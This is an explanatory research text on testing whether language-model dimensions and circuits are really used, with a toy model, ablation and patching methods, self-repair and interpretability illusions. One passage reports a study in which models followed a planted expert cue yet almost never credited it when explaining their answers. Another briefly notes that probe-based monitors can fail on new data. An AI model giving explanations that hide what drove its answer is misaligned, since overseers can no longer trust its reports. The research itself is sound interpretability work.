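With NetDissect on ConvNeXt-base, the typical neuron got its most common name in little more than a quarter of the runs, so a name from a single run would be close to arbitrary. Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that a set of frequent names includes the right one. But they assume that the right name is among the candidates, and they treat the resampled datasets as independent, although all of them come from the same original.

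A stable result can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to respond to cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If most patients with cloudy lungs came from that hospital, every resampled dataset would lead to the same mistake.

Besides the bootstrap, Wilam generated a second full set of prompts for every Python element. The two profiles of an element were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.986. This overstates their stability somewhat, because both sets used the same eight basic code structures for each element. Untrained copies of the model also reached about 0.71, so the prompts and the network's architecture account for part of the agreement. Changing the mix of prompts, by weighting the same prompts differently, typically moved a profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts did.

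Suppose dimension 544 still shifts in new sentences matched for length and wording, its shift is larger than shuffled labels produce, and it still ranks near the top in most resampled datasets. A researcher could then report a reliable association between the dimension and negation in sentences of that kind. The researcher still wouldn't know whether BERT uses the dimension, because none of these checks changes anything inside the model.

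## What would make a dimension a dedicated circuit?

Even a reliable association with negation doesn't make dimension 544 a circuit, because a circuit is a mechanism with several connected parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, in which the nodes are neurons or directions in a layer and the edges are the weights that connect them. One of its examples is a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A unit in a middle layer responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The circuit consists of the window and wheel features, the car unit and the weights between them.

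In language models the nodes are often larger. Wang et al. (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, let any component of the computation be a node, and call a subgraph a circuit if it is responsible for some behaviour. The circuit they describe shows how much a full account contains.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers still use this task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention block, and each one selects certain tokens (it "attends" to them) and copies information from them to the current position.

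The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction Heads do the same by a longer route, with the help of Previous Token Heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads pick up this signal and steer the next heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
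3. Name Mover Heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other two classes are Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when someone removes the regular ones.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. They checked whether Name Mover Heads copy names by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then tested what the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position of the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the S-Inhibition Heads directly, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much. These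 heads therefore pass on where the repeated name is, and very little about which name it is.

The account also predicts mistakes. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" again had no such effect (0.4%). They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

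### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured performance by F, the average score of "Mary" minus the average score of "John" over many such sentences. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. For a circuit C, they calculated F(C) by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They proposed three criteria.

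A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here the difference was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing part. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either one alone gives F = 4. A circuit that contains only the first route is perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission shows when we remove the first route from both: the circuit falls to 0 and the model stays at 4. A circuit is therefore complete if, for every set K of its components,

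|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Randomly chosen sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance.

Minimality rules out superfluous parts. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K for which

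|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

We need the set K because components can be redundant. In the model with two routes, removing one component of the first route changes nothing while the second is intact. If we remove the second route first, removing the same component lowers the result from 4 to 0. In the indirect-object circuit, every component passed with a change of at least 1% of the original performance, which is a low threshold.

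The account has other gaps. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks when they tested the circuit, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed every block after the first. Their sentences also followed only 15 templates. Their map of 26 heads with tested roles is still incomplete, so a high rank is far from enough to call a single coordinate a circuit.

### One coordinate as one node

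Dimension 544 can be at most one node in a circuit, so anyone who claims it belongs to a negation circuit also has to explain what computes its value, what uses that value, and how that leads to the output.

The first part is the easiest to begin, because a researcher can list how much each block added to the coordinate (normalisation aside). The researcher must then explain why certain blocks add more when the sentence contains a negation. Dimension 544 comes from BERT's last layer, so no later attention or MLP block can use it, only the steps that turn the vector into word scores. The researcher would have to explain how a higher value at a gap raises the score of "angry" and lowers that of "happy" in those steps.

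Olah and colleagues attempted an account of this kind for units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Detectors of simpler curves in a similar orientation excite these units, and detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit them. Later units that detect circles and spirals use their output. The researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. They concede that they don't understand many of the smaller weights. But anyone can test their account, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights would change its behavior.

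### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The word "dedicated" adds a further claim, which has three parts:

- Necessity: without the component, the model no longer shows the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: the component is enough to produce a stated effect.
- Specificity: the component does little else.

Anyone who calls a coordinate "sufficient" has to state the effect, because the word has two common meanings. It can mean that changing the coordinate is enough to change the output, as pressing a light switch is enough to turn on a lamp. It can also mean that the coordinate could do the whole task without the rest of the network. A single coordinate can plausibly be sufficient in the first sense, but hardly in the second.

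Each of the three properties can hold without the other two. For example, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small is necessary for the indirect-object task, since removing only that block ruined performance. But it can't do the task by itself, because MLP blocks don't move information between tokens, and it isn't specific to the task, because it processes every token of every text.

The Name Mover Heads are sufficient for the last step of the task, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. The Name Mover Heads are not necessary, because removing all of them from the model lowered its performance by only 5%. They are probably not specific to the task either, because they copy whichever name they attend to and could do so in other tasks.

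A coordinate can be specific to a class without being necessary or sufficient for detecting it. Suppose three coordinates are high for negated sentences and have no other role, and a later unit classifies a sentence as negated if at least two of them are high. Removing one coordinate doesn't change the classification, and neither does raising one in a sentence without negation.

Specificity is the hardest to establish because nobody can test everything else that a component might do. For example, earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences by helping to predict "B" after "A B … A". In the indirect-object circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could easily have thought the heads were dedicated to it.

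Whether a component is necessary also depends on the task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a model design called Coconut separately on graph puzzles and on arithmetic. Coconut reasons in "latent thoughts", vectors that the model feeds back to itself instead of writing out intermediate steps. Removing the latent thoughts hardly affected accuracy on the puzzles (98.0% before, 97.8% after) but reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The puzzle model's latent thoughts contained a readable pattern that resembled a systematic search. A control model without the feedback showed the same pattern, so it was not evidence that the feedback performs the search.

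### Evidence and wording

The table applies these requirements to the four claims about dimension 544. The third column lists results that count against each claim, and the last column gives wording a researcher could use if the evidence supported the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Wording that claims no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dimension shifts between the classes | A difference in averages on new sentences, larger than chance would produce among 768 dimensions | The difference disappears in new sentences of the same kind | "Dimension 544 is higher on average for negated sentences in this dataset." |
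| A classifier relies on it | A substantial weight, and changed verdicts when someone alters the coordinate in the classifier's input | The verdicts stay the same | "This probe relies on dimension 544." |
| The model uses it | Altering the coordinate while BERT runs changes predictions that hinge on negation, and does so more than a matched control | BERT's predictions stay the same under every alteration of the coordinate, including when possible backups are removed | "Changing dimension 544 in this way changed BERT's predictions on these sentences." |
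| It is a dedicated circuit | All of the above for the model's own use, plus necessity, specificity, and a tested account of what writes to the coordinate and what reads it | BERT handles negation as well without the coordinate, or unrelated abilities suffer as much | "On these sentences BERT needs dimension 544 for negation. Removing it did not affect the other tasks we tested. These blocks write to it, and these steps read it." |

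The third claim is hard to refute in practice. If an intervention has no effect, or no more effect than its control, it hasn't shown that BERT uses the coordinate, but it hasn't shown that BERT ignores it either, because a different change or different sentences might have revealed an effect. The fourth claim is easy to refute, since one other task that depends on the coordinate is enough.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed interpretability papers and offer a guide to which wording fits which evidence. They accept "is decodable from" for a probe and "ablating X degrades Y" for an intervention, but treat "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as claims about a unique or necessary mechanism. The most common gap between evidence and wording, found in 41% of claims, was one step on the causal ladder, typically an intervention described as the discovery of a mechanism. Another 12% of claims were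 two steps too strong, as when a probe's accuracy becomes "the model encodes X". These figures are rough because language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately about the strength of the claims. Some researchers may also write "the circuit" just to refer to the one they found.

### Three proposed standards

Three papers from 2026 propose stricter standards for such claims. All three hold that a favourable measurement doesn't establish a mechanism by itself, but they recommend different remedies.

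Joshi and colleagues want the evidence to rule out rival explanations. An intervention that changes the output shows one way to produce the behaviour, but others may work equally well. Evidence about a group of coordinates also doesn't establish what each one means, since the group would carry the same information if its axes were rotated.

Joshi and colleagues also place necessity on the top rung of the causal ladder, because it concerns what would have happened to a particular input without the component. This seems too strict for a neural network. A researcher can run the network again on the same input with one value changed and observe what happens without the component, which is impossible with a patient who has already taken a drug. The result can depend on whether the value is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another sentence. Joshi and colleagues are right that the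 researcher must specify the replacement, and what else stays fixed, before the question of necessity has a definite answer.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, say that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and how it supports that claim. It should then list its assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For a circuit found by activation patching, the assumptions would include three that faithfulness alone doesn't test: that no other route exists, that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour.

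Lin and Liu's evidence that papers neglect to list their assumptions is mixed. They read ten papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as venue, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section. They also wrongly describe the study by Wang and colleagues as patching ten heads and never engaging with the problem of parallel routes. The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, designed the completeness test for this problem and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The case for listing assumptions doesn't depend on these claims, since a reader can test an assumption only if it is stated.

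The third proposal is about experimental controls. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets out a chain of properties that researchers tend to confuse:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

Information is present if a researcher can read it out, and attributed if a few components account for most of the measured effect. It is perturbable if changing the activations changes the output. It is causally used only if the effect depends on what the information is. Changing almost any activation can disturb a model, so the size of the effect should be measured against a control:

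specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

In the experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still use the cue when they produce these explanations.

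In the most promising case, a direction in the model's vectors predicted the cue very well, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named, which the comparison with the random direction had not shown. Eftekharizadeh counts such a result as "not established", not as proof that the model ignores the cue. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the intervention and its control changed the vectors by different amounts, so the result is hard to interpret.

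A similar control for dimension 544 would be to shuffle the labels "negated" and "plain", take the dimension that then ranks first, and change it by the same amount. If BERT's handling of negation suffered just as much, we would learn little about dimension 544 from the original result.

The three standards can lead to different verdicts. Suppose another coordinate is a perfect copy of dimension 544, and BERT can use either. Dimension 544 might pass Eftekharizadeh's test, because changing it could have a larger effect than the shuffled control. Joshi and colleagues would still object to calling it *the* negation mechanism. Lin and Liu would require the researcher to state the assumption that no such copy exists, and either test it or say what would count against it. Stating the assumption helps other researchers see what to check, though it doesn't make the assumption true. The proposals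 therefore work best together, with a control for the effect, a search for alternatives before using the word "the", and a list of the researcher's assumptions.

### When an association is enough

These standards are arguably too strict for a finding that was never meant to explain the model. Ranking 768 dimensions by class-mean shift takes one run over the examples, while testing every pair of dimensions by intervention would take 294,528 experiments, each over many sentences. The ranking gives the researcher a short list to start with, and its errors matter little if the researcher then tests those dimensions by intervention. However, it can leave out a dimension that matters only in combination with others.

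Some uses, such as monitoring, require only accuracy and not a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, which they call pragmatic interpretability. Under it, researchers should choose measurable tasks that matter for their final goal and judge methods by the results. They agree that different uses need different knowledge. A classifier works equally well on any axes that keep the classes linearly separable, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual element that carries it. They cite a 2026 study of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models as an example of careful language, because it reports how well the probes perform and where they fail to generalise, without claiming that the model "represents" anything.

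Their objection is that good results on one set of texts don't show whether a monitor will work on another. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. Knowing the mechanism could help predict such failures, but an operator who can regularly check the monitor against newly labelled texts can detect them without that knowledge. The association is then enough as long as the monitor keeps passing these checks and nobody cites its accuracy as evidence of how the model handles negation.

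## How is a dimension tested by intervention, and how can the test mislead?

To find out whether a model uses a coordinate, a researcher changes the coordinate's value while the model is running and lets the later steps continue from the new value. If the output stays the same, the coordinate may still matter. If the output changes, the cause may have nothing to do with the classes. A model with four coordinates is enough to show both errors. It computes the score

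s = 2(x₁ − 2.5) + x₂ + x₃ + 0·x₄

and outputs "negated" if s is positive and "not negated" if s is negative. It receives only two kinds of input:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not negated | 2.5 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Shift between the classes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | |

The model is always right. A ranking by class-mean shift puts x₄ first, x₂ and x₃ in joint second place, and x₁ last.

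### Five ways to change a value

Researchers mostly choose among five interventions:

- Zero ablation sets the value to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the coordinate's average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the coordinate's value on another input, drawn at random.
- Activation patching sets it to the value from a chosen second input, usually one that differs from the original only in the property of interest.
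- Shifting moves the value towards the other class by adding the difference between the class means, or some multiple of it. Antverg and Belinkov call this translation.

Shifting preserves an input's distance from its class mean. If the class means are 1 and −1 and a sentence has the value 1.3, a full shift gives −0.7, which is still 0.3 above the class mean, while patching gives the second sentence's value. In the toy model, values don't vary within a class, so a full shift and a patch from the other class give the same result.

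The table gives the toy model's accuracy after each change, with equal numbers of inputs from each class. "Undecided" means the score is exactly 0.

| Coordinates changed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% | undecided |
| x₂ and x₃ | undecided | undecided | 0% |
| x₁ | 50% | 100% | 100% |

No intervention on x₄ has any effect, although x₄ shifts most, because its weight is zero.

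Zeroing either x₂ or x₃ alone halves the scores to 1 and −1, so every decision stays the same. A researcher who zeroes one coordinate at a time and looks only at decisions would conclude that neither matters, although the model has no other way to tell the classes apart. Zeroing both leaves a score of 0 for every input. Recording the score as well as the decision helps, because the score changes even when only one coordinate is zeroed.

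Patching x₂ has twice the effect of removing it, because it changes a contribution of 1 to −1 instead of 0. If we shift x₂ by twice the difference between the class means, it goes from 1 to −3 and the score goes from 2 to −2. The decision flips, but only because x₂ now has a value that no real input produces.

Zeroing x₁ lowers every score by 5, to −3 or −7. The model then outputs "not negated" for every input, and its accuracy falls to 50%. But x₁ carries no information about the class. Accuracy falls because the later steps depend on x₁ being 2.5, and mean ablation and resampling both leave it at that value.

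An ablation can therefore do harm either by removing information or by giving the later layers a value they don't normally receive. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama make this distinction in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* and compare several replacements. They use "neuron" for the values inside an attention block just before its output matrix. When they replaced a random half of these values in the language model Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and 51% with peak ablation, which sets each value to its most common level. Zero ablation did nearly as well as the others because most of these values centre on zero anyway, unlike x₁.

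Resampling did far more damage and left accuracy at only 18% to 27%. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or text that another model had generated. Such values, unlike a constant, can carry information about the wrong text. Resampling from a closely matched sentence is a different and usually milder test, so researchers should state where the values came from.

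### A protocol

A careful test of a high-ranking dimension has six steps:

1. Choose the dimensions on one set of sentences, then fix the list.
2. Intervene on new sentences while the model runs, using more than one kind of replacement.
3. Measure the target behaviour, both as decisions and as the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong answer.
4. Measure behaviours that should not change, such as predictions in sentences without a negation.
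5. Change the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers in the same way, and repeat this for many random choices.
6. Replace the chosen dimensions with their values from other inputs, including some of the same class.

The random units in step 5 should also have activations of about the same typical size as the chosen units. Zeroing a unit that is already close to zero hardly changes it, so the chosen units could seem more important just because their activations are larger.

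Step 6 shows the difference between x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ with its value from any other input changes nothing, so whatever x₁ does, it doesn't distinguish one input from another. Replacing x₂ with its value from another input in the same class also changes nothing, but using a value from the other class removes the whole score. For dimension 544, a value from another negated sentence should leave BERT's handling of negation intact, and a value from a sentence without negation should disturb it.

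### The Lion King neurons

Step 5 is common practice, but step 6 is less common. An experiment on real models shows how much step 6 can matter. It began with a demonstration in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

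The group clearly affects the answer. But Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that the essay doesn't report how Goodfire removed the neurons, why there were 18, or whether fewer would have been enough. Yavuz could not run the 32B model and instead studied groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. All interventions acted on MLP neurons at the last token of the question.

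In a first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as A for Paris and B for Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the right letter's score minus the wrong letter's. For each question, Yavuz picked the 12 neurons whose removal lowered the margin most, as measured directly or estimated from gradients.

The 12 neurons passed the usual checks. Zeroing them lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly, and the pattern held when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons still lowered the margin by 24%.

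Then Yavuz replaced the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The neurons' values hardly vary between questions. They typically differed from their average over the other questions by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Like x₁, the model depends on these neurons staying near their usual values, but there is no evidence that they carry anything about Paris or Stockholm. They may still carry something that all ten questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter.

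For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 chains of questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz ran the simpler question about the main character, copied the values of 12 chosen neurons into the run on the full question, and checked whether the model now scored "Simba" higher than "Scar". The analysis included only chains that a model had answered correctly and by a clear enough margin.

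| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains in the analysis | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| The same for the Lion King chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
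| Median fall in the margin, values from the chain's simpler question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median fall in the margin, values from another chain's full question | 85% | 92% | 85% |

A fall of more than 100% means the preference has reversed. When the models wrote out their answers, 26 of the 32 began with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" or "France".

These neurons did carry some information about their own chain. When Yavuz used them on a different chain, with values from that chain's own simpler question, the margin typically fell by only 9% to 18%. But values from an unrelated question produced about half of the original effect (last row of the table), so part of that effect comes from disrupting the right answer, regardless of what the new values contain. Zeroing can disrupt an answer without replacing it with the intermediate one. When asked for the country where the painter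 of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Leonardo da Vinci" after patching, but "France" after Yavuz zeroed a group of neurons chosen for that test.

The full group was rarely necessary. In many chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, so neither was the only group that could do so. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The same thing happens in the toy model if x₁ is 2.4, which makes the score for a negated input 1.8 instead of 2. Patching either x₂ or x₃ alone then gives −0.2 and flips the decision. If x₁ is 2.6, neither patch alone flips it. The number of neurons that "suffice" therefore depends on the original margin.

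The study has a single author, and its models have between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz drew only one random group per question, chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, and identified the non-overlapping subsets by their margins without checking what the model would write. The percentages are therefore rough, and they don't apply to Goodfire's own 18 neurons. But one clear case is enough to establish that a group of neurons can beat random neurons, work on new questions and still show no sign of carrying their content.

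### Redundant groups and rival explanations

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the same redundancy on a larger scale in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for groups of neurons that work together on many texts. For each of ten million texts, they scored each neuron by multiplying its value by the gradient of the model's prediction, and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together on these lists more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used an algorithm to split the resulting network into "communities".

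One community consists of six neurons in six layers. It helps the model to continue with a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of each ablation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after,

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the change. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token and its probability falls to one half, D is 0.69.

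In 8,000 texts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median D of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The researchers also kept the six and zeroed all but four of the other 86,000 or so MLP neurons in their six layers, which gave a median D of only 0.053. The four they spared rank among the most important neurons in more than a fifth of all texts. The attention blocks and the MLP blocks of the other 26 layers kept running, so the six neurons are sufficient only for the contribution of their own six layers.

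Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 texts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still zeroed:

| Neurons of the community kept | Average D |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest one | 0.68 |
| All but the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. This neuron is a real counterpart of x₂. In another community, which copies a name from earlier in the text, not every neuron is redundant, and removing a single one raised the average D from 0.05 to 7.37.

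All these tests used zero ablation, so the six neurons, like those in Yavuz's first study, might only supply a constant that the model always needs. That seems unlikely, because 99.7% of the texts on which the full community passed its tests ended in "an". But the researchers tested a community only on texts where at least one member already ranked high, which makes this result more likely. Communities also explain only part of what the model does, accounting for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new texts, against 3% for a random baseline.

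When a model has redundant parts, several explanations of the same decisions can be correct. In the toy model, we can set every coordinate except x₂ to its average, and the model still gets every decision right. The same is true if we keep only x₃. By this test, "x₂ decides" and "x₃ decides" are both faithful explanations, although they share no coordinate.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each faithful and with few parts.

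### Self-repair

Redundant components can operate in parallel, like x₂ and x₃. A later component can also change its output after an ablation, as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit do. Researchers call this self-repair.

The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything else keeps its original value. The total effect is the change when the later layers respond to the ablation. An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect.

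McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the score of the model's original answer more than before. In addition, some late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

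Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks with spare components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They could only speculate about other causes. They ablated whole layers, so their 70% figure can't be applied to single coordinates.

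*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a component can look like a "backup" that "repairs" damage without having a switch that turns it on when something fails. Suppose we add a coordinate x₅ = −0.5x₂ to the toy model and include it in the score with a weight of 1. For a negated input, the score is now 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If we zero x₂ but hold x₅ at −0.5, the score falls by 1. If we let x₅ respond, it becomes 0 and the score falls by only 0.5. x₅ seems to have repaired half the damage, but it has followed the same rule throughout. It normally cancels half of x₂'s contribution, and with x₂ at zero there is nothing to cancel. The paper calls such a component a counterweight.

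A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a switch, so they varied the strength of the intervention. Suppose a neuron has the value a for a true statement and a′ for a matching false one. Let m be the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the neuron the other statement's value. If x₅-like components are at work, their contribution should change in a straight line:

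contribution = constant + γλ

where γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes the signal on. A switch would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, and then jump.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict, and changed these by different doses. They then measured the contributions of 81 later components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to the doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

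These results fit gradual counterweights much better than sudden switches, but only for one task and one kind of component. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven acted as counterweights. The other three remain unexplained, and nobody has repeated the test on the Chinchilla model.

The dose formula also shows why zero ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Zeroing it gives a true statement a dose of −2, which takes it beyond the value for false ones. It gives a false statement a dose of 2, which doubles the neuron's existing signal. The class difference disappears, but neither statement receives a neutral value. x₁ receives no dose because a′ − a is zero, so the claim that every ablation is a dose holds only for components that differ between the classes.

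The size of an effect also depends on how far the intervention moves the value. Ahmad and colleagues report that their main neurons carry 53% to 57% of the verdict, but they measured this by giving the neurons the opposite value. By the same measure, x₂ would carry 100% of the toy model's score, because patching it takes the score from 2 to 0, even though x₂ supplies only half of the score. If the verdict also responds linearly, removing the main neurons' class signal without reversing it would reduce the verdict by a little over a quarter.

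### Patching along a direction

So far, each intervention has acted on coordinates or on larger components. Since a feature may lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, researchers also patch directions. If v is a direction of length 1, x the original vector and x′ the vector from the second input, the patched vector is

x + (v·x′ − v·x) v

Patching along v replaces the component of x along v and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as if v carried the feature, even if the model doesn't normally use v for that feature.

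The toy model already has the two ingredients. The class changes x₄, but x₄ doesn't affect the output. They call such a direction disconnected. x₁ would affect the output, but it never changes, so they call it dormant. Patching either one alone does nothing. Now let v point equally along both, so that v = (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71), and patch a negated input with values from one that is not negated. Along v the two inputs differ by 6 × 0.71 = 4.24, entirely because of x₄. The patch spreads this difference over both coordinates and lowers each by 3. The patched vector is

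(−0.5, 1, 1, 0)

and its score is 2(−0.5 − 2.5) + 1 + 1 = −4. The decision flips. In the reverse direction the score becomes 4, so patching along v flips every decision the model makes. A researcher might conclude that the model stores the class along v. In fact the patch has given x₁ a value it never has otherwise, and has opened a route that the model doesn't use.

This illusion requires disconnected directions, and MLP layers have many. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block computes 3,072 neuron values, and its output matrix maps them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons therefore have no effect on the block's output.

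Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in an MLP layer that had no important role in the earlier circuit analysis of the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. They patched between two sentences that had the same names in opposite order. A successful patch should reduce the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

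| What they patched | Reduction of the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 47% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% |

Patching the whole layer slightly *increased* the gap, although the layer contains the trained direction. Removing a part of the direction that has no effect on the output eliminated most of the patch's effect. Both results are signs of the illusion. The direction in the residual stream showed neither sign, and the researchers regard it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

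The same checks work in the toy model. If we patch x₁ and x₄ completely, the vector receives only values that occur in real inputs, and the decision doesn't change. If we take x₄ out of v, only x₁ is left, and patching it does nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as one. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit Makelov and colleagues' examples with advancing the field.

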